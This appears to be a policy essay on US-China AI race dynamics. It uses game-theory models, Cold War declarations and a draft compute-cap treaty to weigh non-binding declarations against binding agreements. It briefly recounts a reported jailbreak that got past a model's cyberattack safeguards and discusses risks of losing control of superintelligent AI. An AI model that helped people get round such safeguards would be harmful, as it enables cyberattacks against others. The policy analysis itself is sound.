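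A Chinese leader could reasonably have read Amodei's proposal as a request to slow down while staying behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to compute. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both sides. Xi does call for international cooperation on AI, but his proposals are mostly about sharing and spreading the technology, for example through an open-source community among the BRICS countries.

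On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Earlier export controls had focused on chips and the tools that power AI, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out, and had not restricted access to the models themselves.

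The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The company replied that the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the order on social media, writing that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles". Officials soon let selected organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners.

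Sceptics can cite this order as support. It kept foreigners away from American models but put no cap on what American developers could train, and it left officials free to reverse it after 18 days. A treaty would have taken away some of that freedom. But the order also shows that a government can control a frontier developer when it wants to. With one letter, officials took offline a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

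### A game in which racing always pays

A simple game with two states can test whether the sceptics' conclusion follows from their premises. Each state either restrains itself, by keeping to a limit on frontier AI, or races. A higher number means that a state values the result more.

| Outcome | First version: prisoner's dilemma | Second version: trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
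| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. American leaders do better by racing in both cases, so they don't need to predict what China will do. Chinese leaders face the same payoffs. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

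Trust does not solve this problem, because an American president who was certain that China would restrain itself could still gain by racing. A declaration changes the choice only if breaking it lowers the state's payoff by more than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, racing still brings 3.5, against 3 for restraint, if the other side restrains itself, and 0.5 against 0 if it races. With a penalty of 1.5, those payoffs from racing fall to 2.5 and minus 0.5, so restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. Sceptics doubt that breaking a non-binding text on AI would ever hurt a great power that much, especially if rivals took a long time to notice.

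The states could deter racing by making future restraint conditional. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races every year after that. A state that breaks the limit gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It does at least as well by restraining itself if each year brings at least a one-in-three chance of another round. Many rivals cooperate this way without a court, but it depends on the victim still being able to retaliate. If a single year of racing alone could produce an irreversible lead, later rounds might not matter.

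### A game in which reassurance can work

In the trust game, mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone only 3. Each state now prefers to restrain itself if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races, because racing then yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Political scientists often call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare.

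The right choice depends on how likely the other side is to show restraint. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. At 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. At 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. A declaration or a visible pause that raised a state's confidence from 60% to 70% could change what it did, even without any penalty for breaking a promise.

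Each leader also has to consider what the other believes. If Xi wanted mutual restraint but thought Trump saw only a 50% chance of it, he should expect Trump to race and would have to race himself. The confidence each side needs also rises with the damage to a state that restrains itself alone. If that outcome were worth minus 4 instead of 0, each side would need to be about 86% sure that the other would show restraint. Fear of an irreversible defeat makes it harder for the two governments to reassure each other, even where both would rather stop.

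In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained how fear between states grows. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. They arm in response, and the first state sees this as a threat. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Under those conditions, a government that wants only to protect itself behaves much like one that plans to attack.

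AI that finds flaws in software fits the second condition, because defenders can use it to repair the same flaws that attackers can use it to exploit. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a group of partners so that they could secure critical software, according to Gold. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, saw American models with this ability as a danger. In an essay reported by KPBS, he warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find vulnerabilities at scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. It is less clear that attackers have the advantage, since a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, but that is unlikely to reassure a government that has not finished repairing its own systems.

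### What makes states more likely to race

States that believe the winner will dominate the loser are pushed towards a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone becomes more attractive and restraining alone more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so more caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

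The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When teams do not know how capable anyone is, including themselves, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety), where *n* is the number of teams. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams would choose full safety, but five would each choose 0.4, giving a 60% chance of disaster. If those five teams halved their enmity, the chance would fall to 20%.

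The number of rivals in AI depends on who counts as one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in 37 countries. With so many programmes, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. But most countries lack the chips and specialists to train a frontier model, so Roussel and colleagues consider it reasonable to model only two states. Limiting access to large computing clusters might keep the number of rivals low, but it would not reduce the enmity between the two states that remained.

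Knowing more about a rival's progress can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, about 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everything. The risk rises because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This counts against inspections, which could show each side exactly how close the other is.

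Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that this result depends on how large a lead a state needs. In their model, knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk when a small lead brings a large advantage, but it usually lowers the risk when a state needs a large lead to gain much. Inspectors could reduce the danger of revealing capabilities by checking whether a state keeps to a limit without reporting how good its models are. But a rival could still judge progress from products on sale. KPBS reports that Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures.

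In these models, players calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined how people behave. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but its risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' willingness to take risks did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also reflected early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an uncontrolled AI system could harm both sides. Governments also have advisers and more time to think. Even so, the result suggests that fear of losing a race can distort judgement as well as change the payoffs.

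### A race nobody can win safely

Opponents of racing answer that winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, but they reject the payoffs it assumes. They argue that supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race and leaves less time for caution. They conclude that these points suggest racing is against a state's own interest.

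Fear of losing control can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. If any race, whether one state or both take part, carries an expected loss of 2 for everyone, racing alone brings 2 instead of 4. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither state wants to break a limit that the other is keeping. But if China races anyway, the United States gets minus 1 by racing and minus 2 by restraining, because the danger exists whether or not it takes part. Restraint is therefore best for each state when the other is more likely than not to restrain.

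In Roussel and colleagues' more detailed model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good. The figures below come from their formulas for two evenly matched states, using their settings.

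| Settings | Cost above which neither breaks a mutual pause | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about what it takes to win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in a trust game. A cost of 1.6 seems low for an event that might kill everyone, which suggests that a mutual pause could be in both states' interest. A mutual pause is harder to reach when the contest is unequal. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides behave alike. The leader would pause at any cost above about 1.4, even if its rival raced, but the rival would keep racing against a paused leader until the cost reached about 3.6. Between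 those figures, the leader would pause while its rival raced, which would give the rival a chance to win.

The result depends heavily on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys they admit are uncertain. The model also assumes that a small risk brings only a small gain in speed. A government might believe that racing brought the same gain in speed at a 1% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the cost needed to sustain a mutual pause would then rise from 1.6 to about 38. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

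Sceptics can accept that uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe and still favour racing. They argue that if a rival will build the technology anyway, restraint does not remove the danger and gives up any influence over how the technology is developed. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on safety. The weakness of this argument is that both governments can make it, since each may consider itself the more responsible one, and if both race to build a safety margin, neither will have one. Even Amodei, while calling for a slowdown, warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

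Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. More recent official statements give this view less support. In New Delhi, Kratsios welcomed the summits' shift in focus from safety to action and impact. Trump's "bad elements" could mean almost anything, and Chen's warning concerned AI in the hands of China's enemies. None of the three described a risk of his own country losing control of its AI systems.

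This evidence suggests that the two governments currently see AI more as a prisoner's dilemma than as a trust game, and Kratsios may see even less reason for restraint. If he believes that limits would mainly waste the technology's benefits, he would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and no reassurance from China would change his choice. The trust game would fit better if leaders accepted something like the 15% estimate and believed that their rivals did too. A president who feared losing control of AI but expected China to race would still have a reason to race.

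## The case for starting with non-binding declarations

A government may be willing to halt large training runs, but only if its rival does the same, so it needs some reason to think the rival will. Supporters of non-binding declarations believe a public statement of intent can provide part of that reason, though few expect it to restrain a state determined to race.

### Why governments choose texts that do not bind them

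*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) describes informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. They range from spoken deals to detailed written ones. A government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise easier to believe. Lipson argued that informal agreements, by contrast, are useful because their status is less clear.

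Non-binding declarations are also quicker to make than treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It capped the size of underground nuclear tests, but did not enter into force until December 1990. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can issue or revise a declaration alone. Some bargains also depend on secrecy. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession it did not want to defend in public.

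Being able to revise a limit easily is most useful when governments don't know what the limit's drawbacks will be. With a declaration, a state can try a cap on training runs for a year and change the figure if it proves wrong.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman found it puzzling that states so often leave monitoring or a way to settle disputes out of their agreements, since promises between states are already hard to believe. Part of his explanation is that a stronger commitment makes breaches rarer, but the states lose more when one happens. Suppose two states together gain 5 from an agreement that holds. A declaration has a 20% chance of failing, and they lose 1 in the resulting quarrel. A treaty has a 10% chance of failing, but they lose 10 in the quarrel. The declaration is better, since it is worth 3.8 on average and the treaty 3.5. But if the breach itself does more than 3 in damage,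 apart from the quarrel, the treaty is better because it halves the risk of a breach. People who expect a secret AI project to be catastrophic therefore have a reason to want a treaty, even if breaking it would cause a worse dispute.

### How a declaration could change what a state does

A declaration may help each side judge what the other intends. In the trust game described earlier, a government prefers restraint only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint too. Suppose Washington puts that chance at 60%, and Beijing then signs a declaration. If a Chinese government that planned restraint would sign nine times out of ten, and one that planned to race would sign only half the time, Washington should raise its estimate to 73% and would now prefer restraint. If both kinds of government were equally likely to sign, Washington would have no reason to change its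 estimate.

A declaration gives other governments useful information only if signing is harder for a government that plans to break its word than for one that plans to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this is often not the case. In the trust game, a state that races does better if its rival holds back, so even a government that intends to race wants its rival to believe the declaration. Signing therefore has to require something such a government would be reluctant to do, such as cancelling a project or admitting observers.

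Domestic critics can also use a declaration to judge their own government. This works only if they are free to organise and somebody the government depends on listens to them. The wording must also be precise enough for an outsider to show a breach. It is hard to show that a government has breached a commitment to "responsible development", but a promise to publish safety tests before each release lets a critic ask for a particular document by a particular date.

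A declaration may also invite the other side to match it. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one superpower should announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out whatever its rival did, and take further steps if the rival responded. The rival has to be able to see the step and believe that it involved a real sacrifice. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adds that a response is more likely when both sides are at a similar stage of military modernisation. If a developer pauses just after finishing a large training run, a rival halfway through its own run will notice that the developer is giving up little.

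Finally, a declaration can prepare for a treaty. Officials agree on vocabulary and get used to meeting, and engineers get a chance to work out what an inspector could measure. This requires someone to keep pressing for a treaty. Otherwise, governments that have already won credit for signing the declaration may see no reason to take on a legal obligation, and the declaration will replace the treaty.

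### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

President Dwight Eisenhower saw the appeal of a nuclear test moratorium well before he agreed to one. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954, according to records published by the National Security Archive. He was reluctant to overrule his Atomic Energy Commission, but in 1958 his scientific advisers gave him stronger arguments. Test-ban talks opened in Geneva that October, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

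The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing while they negotiated a test ban, though no treaty required them to. The Americans carried out 77 tests and the Soviets 34 in 1958, and neither carried out any in 1959 or 1960.

The nuclear testing moratorium held back people who wanted to test. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, records that when Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted to resume testing because they thought the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered national security. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes similar pressure on Eisenhower. Kennedy had campaigned strongly for a test ban, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that as president he promised not to resume tests in the air.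 Going back on that would have embarrassed him.

By then the commitment had already weakened. In December 1959 Eisenhower had announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare for tests in the autumn, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The tests began on 1 September and included an explosion of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

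The moratorium restrained both sides for 34 months, but the Americans had no warning that it would end. Khrushchev's 1958 promise was poor evidence of what he would do in 1961, after relations had collapsed over Berlin. Other countries could also detect a large explosion from a distance, which helped the moratorium hold, but they may not be able to detect a large training run that way.

The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it came into force that October. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground, which avoided the dispute over on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections, partly for fear that they would reveal how far it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons. The moratorium probably contributed something to the treaty, because the Geneva talks had shown what each side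 would accept. But Atomic Archive gives more weight to public alarm about fallout from the tests that followed the moratorium's collapse, and the missile crisis had also frightened both leaders.

Even the binding treaty came to depend on an informal arrangement. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, which may have breached the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two superpowers had an understanding that spared them public criticism over these incidents.

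The collapse of 1961 also made a later offer harder to accept. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests from 6 August 1985 until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20. Bidgood and Revill cite Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, as recalling that officials who remembered Khrushchev were determined "never to be taken in again". They had other reasons to refuse. The United States was in the middle of a nuclear modernisation programme while the Soviet one had slowed, and Ronald Reagan claimed that the Soviets had simply finished their tests. Gorbachev had also announced the moratorium publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. Still, his offer revived the subject. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and the two governments ran a joint verification experiment in 1988 and ratified the Threshold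 Test Ban Treaty in 1990.

### Helsinki and the monitoring groups

On 1 August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it agreed to language on human rights, family reunification and the movement of information. The signatories stated that the document was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that the human rights text alarmed some members of the Politburo, and that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured them the government would remain master in its own house. Soviet newspapers printed the whole document.

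In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of Soviet breaches of the Helsinki Final Act. Groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia followed within a year. Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Act in Charter 77, and Americans founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. The activists could quote a promise that their own rulers had signed and published. They also had a recurring audience, because the signatories had agreed to meet again to review progress.

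At first the Soviet government punished them. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. The Moscow group disbanded in September 1982, when only three members were still free. Emigration of Soviet Jews, which Western governments watched as a measure of compliance, fell from about 51,000 people in 1979 to fewer than 1,000 in 1984.

Soviet policy changed only after Gorbachev came to power, and he began releasing political prisoners in 1986. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the activists and their Western allies had made human rights a condition of the better relations Gorbachev wanted. A sceptic could answer that a failing economy would have forced him to seek better relations anyway. The Final Act gave the monitoring groups their purpose and their name, but their effect on Soviet conduct took more than ten years to appear and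 is hard to separate from other changes at the time.

The military provisions of the Helsinki Final Act are better evidence that a declaration can prepare a treaty. In 1975 the signatories promised to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, extended the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse, again without making a treaty. By the time they negotiated binding limits on conventional forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, American inspectors had already visited Soviet exercises.

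### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large reductions in American nuclear forces on live television. He intended to make them whether or not Moscow responded. Gorbachev replied eight days later by announcing Soviet reductions.

| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range, on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
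| Short-range, at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
| Heavy bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
| Intercontinental missiles | Take those due for elimination under the new START treaty off alert | Take 503 off alert |

Bush made further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin responded the next day. Yeltsin also reaffirmed Gorbachev's promises on behalf of the new Russian state and expanded them somewhat, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, although some of those weapons would have been removed without the initiatives. By May 1992 Russia had brought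 back the short-range warheads from the other former Soviet republics.

It helped that both countries had largely finished their military build-ups and that Bush's team contacted Gorbachev before the speech. Koch describes Gorbachev's first reaction as cautious but positive. Several of Bush's measures were also expensive to reverse because they involved destroying weapons or cancelling programmes.

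Neither government could confirm what the other had done with its short-range warheads, because the initiatives included no inspections of them and no agreed count from which to measure reductions. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 differed by thousands. Russia later claimed to have cut its short-range arsenal by three-quarters, but it published no totals, and in 2004 an American official expressed concern that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that Bush's pledge to keep short-range nuclear weapons off ships covered only "normal circumstances", which implied that he could send them back in a crisis. The United States did not decide to retire the last of its nuclear warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles until 2010, according to Sokov and Potter's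 *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*.

Both sides also wanted much of what they promised. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried about who controlled Soviet warheads. Sokov and Potter write that Moscow was especially worried about those in Central Asia and the Caucasus. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time that Gorbachev had been urging many of Bush's measures for years. Both governments also had financial motives, as Bush faced a budget deficit of about $200 billion and a Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles.

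But Gorbachev had not carried out those measures before Bush spoke. Bidgood and Revill cite the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who recorded that many senior political and military officials doubted the American offer was genuine and needed persuading. Bush's public commitment gave Gorbachev something to show them. It probably explains the timing and form of the Soviet withdrawals that autumn, even if financial trouble would eventually have forced some of them.

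### Would they have done it anyway?

The main objection to declarations comes from research on treaties. Some scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes a breach, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered them in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagined a school board member who counts mistakes at school concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals but play as accurately as those in a district that made no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now choose easier music. Governments also choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

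Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. States have more to gain from cheating on a deeper agreement, so deterring them takes a heavier punishment. In their worked example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by suspending the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

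Downs and colleagues found little depth in most arms control agreements. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, of 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The second, signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%. START and the other treaties at the end of the Cold War required much deeper cuts, with little provision for enforcement. But they hesitated to count these treaties as counterexamples, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

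The same doubt applies to the withdrawals of 1991. Declarations are also easier to sign than treaties, so a government can more easily fill one with things it has already decided to do. Sometimes a government instead promises more in a declaration than it would in a treaty, because the consequences of failing are milder. Its compliance may then look poor even though the declaration led it to do part of what it promised. The share of promises kept doesn't measure how much the declaration achieved in either case.

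Supporters can reply that this objection assumes governments foresee the effects of what they sign. Gromyko did not expect the Final Act to produce a network of monitors. People within a government also disagree, and a declaration can help one faction against another, as it apparently did in Washington in 1961 and in Moscow in 1991. Downs and colleagues accept that new ideas and domestic political change have produced more cooperation than enforcement has, but they doubt policymakers know how to cause such changes deliberately.

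They also concede that their argument is weak where states have little incentive to cheat, as in a trust game with confident players. If frontier AI is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, a declaration will mostly record what governments already wanted.

The best evidence that a declaration had an effect would be a plan that changed after it. Investigators could compare a state's conduct after signing with its earlier budgets and schedules, and with the conduct of similar states that did not sign. They could also look for officials who argued for the forbidden activity and lost because of the declaration, and examine what the state did when the activity became more attractive. By these standards, the test moratorium had an effect until September 1961, since testing stopped abruptly and the Pentagon's objections are on record. The evidence is weaker for the 1991 withdrawals because both leaders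 had strong reasons of their own to act, although the Soviet response came quickly and despite internal doubts.

The political scientist Koremenos (2011) found very little research on informal international agreements and knew of no systematic test of the main claims about when they work best. For AI, convincing evidence that a declaration had worked would be a government delaying or dropping a training run or military project it had already paid for, with records of officials citing the declaration as the reason.

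## The case for a binding treaty, and what could make breaking it costly

People who think a single secret AI project could end in catastrophe want a binding treaty now, rather than waiting to see whether declarations work. The treaty would ban the most dangerous work everywhere, let inspectors check for it, and set penalties severe enough to deter any government from breaking it. The penalties are the hardest part to design, because the states most able to break the treaty would also have to enforce it.

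*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar case in *Persuasion*. He argues that an international ban on superintelligence is the only solution because nobody knows how to control such a system. Countries that joined his treaty would ban superintelligence development at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that attempted it. He notes that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits.

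*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argued that warnings from technology executives require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A week later, two of those executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council and asked for verifiable guardrails. Amodei also wanted an explicit ban on using AI to build biological weapons (Business Today, *'Poorly managed AI poses existential risk'*). Kratsios replied for the White House that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development".

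Miotti accepts that Washington has little interest in international cooperation, but says that people were just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record is weak evidence for a treaty, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, after 25 years without nuclear use, and it mainly limits who may have the weapons.

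The NPT's record is also a worrying precedent for an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT has 191 parties and generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty has to work much better than the NPT.

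### What the draft agreement requires

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else develop it on its territory, and the training caps described earlier would put this promise into practice. Each party would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty from developing it. Governments would have to punish researchers who did prohibited work on more efficient training methods or better AI chips, but work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

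Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the size limit and bring it into a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. The treaty's technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. The treaty's governing council could limit annual world chip production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty.

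The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. They would appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, set its budget and make all decisions by consensus. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show the technical body its code and training data, and inspectors from either power could turn it down. The two powers could also agree to amend the treaty, while other parties could only suggest amendments. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and they allow for more members later. France or India might still object to accepting rules that two foreign governments can rewrite.

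| Step | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Find, declare and consolidate large clusters | 120 days after the treaty enters into force |
| Update the register of clusters | Every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Acknowledge another party's accusation | 36 hours |
| Explain the suspicious activity | 5 days |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection |
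| Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

The consensus rule also lets the United States and China each block enforcement against itself. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so the United States could veto one on its own soil. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with permanent inspectors at declared sites and separate American and Chinese intelligence work, but even if one power caught the other cheating, the council could not act without the cheater's consent.

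The time limits may also be too long for an open breach. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s could pass the banned threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A government that expelled the inspectors and restarted such a cluster could use about 40 times that amount of compute in the five days it had to explain itself.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch one route that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other before major training runs, and would negotiate the ban itself only in the third stage. Supporters of a treaty can therefore agree with supporters of declarations on the first step, but they think a declaration alone would leave the danger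 in place.

### Whether penalties make treaties work

In a 2022 article in the journal *PNAS*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the research on what treaties achieve. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports their main finding that treaties have often fallen short of their aims, except in trade and finance. Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that enforcement was the main feature drafters could change to make treaties in other fields more effective.

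This supports the case for penalties, though less strongly than it first appears. Governments may accept enforcement more readily when they already plan to comply, which is the problem Downs and colleagues identified. Treaties with penalties could therefore have better records even if the penalties did nothing. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than long-term legal mechanisms alone. A declaration might also lead governments to treat a rule as normal.

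Trade treaties can be enforced by retaliation in kind, an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another. If the loser does not comply, the winner may raise its own tariffs. If the United States broke an AI treaty, the matching response would be for China to start its own large training runs. International law often permits a state to suspend its obligations towards a party that has seriously broken a treaty, but here that would add to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

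The penalty therefore has to be something else, such as losing access to chips or markets. It also has to work even when a powerful member objects. The WTO's appeals body stopped taking new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Making sure nobody goes first

If a treaty takes effect only after a state's rivals have joined, that state doesn't have to restrain itself alone. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states before it could take effect. It did not require ratification by France and China, which already had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992. If the treaty had waited for them, it would have taken effect 22 years later.

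The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of requiring ratification by a long list of named states. It cannot enter into force until all 44 states on its list ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons instead required ratification by any 50 states. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

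A treaty limiting frontier AI would need to include at least the United States and China. Including the countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them would close more gaps, but each added country could delay the treaty or demand something in return for signing. The deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues run from the treaty's entry into force, but the draft doesn't specify which countries must ratify it before it takes effect.

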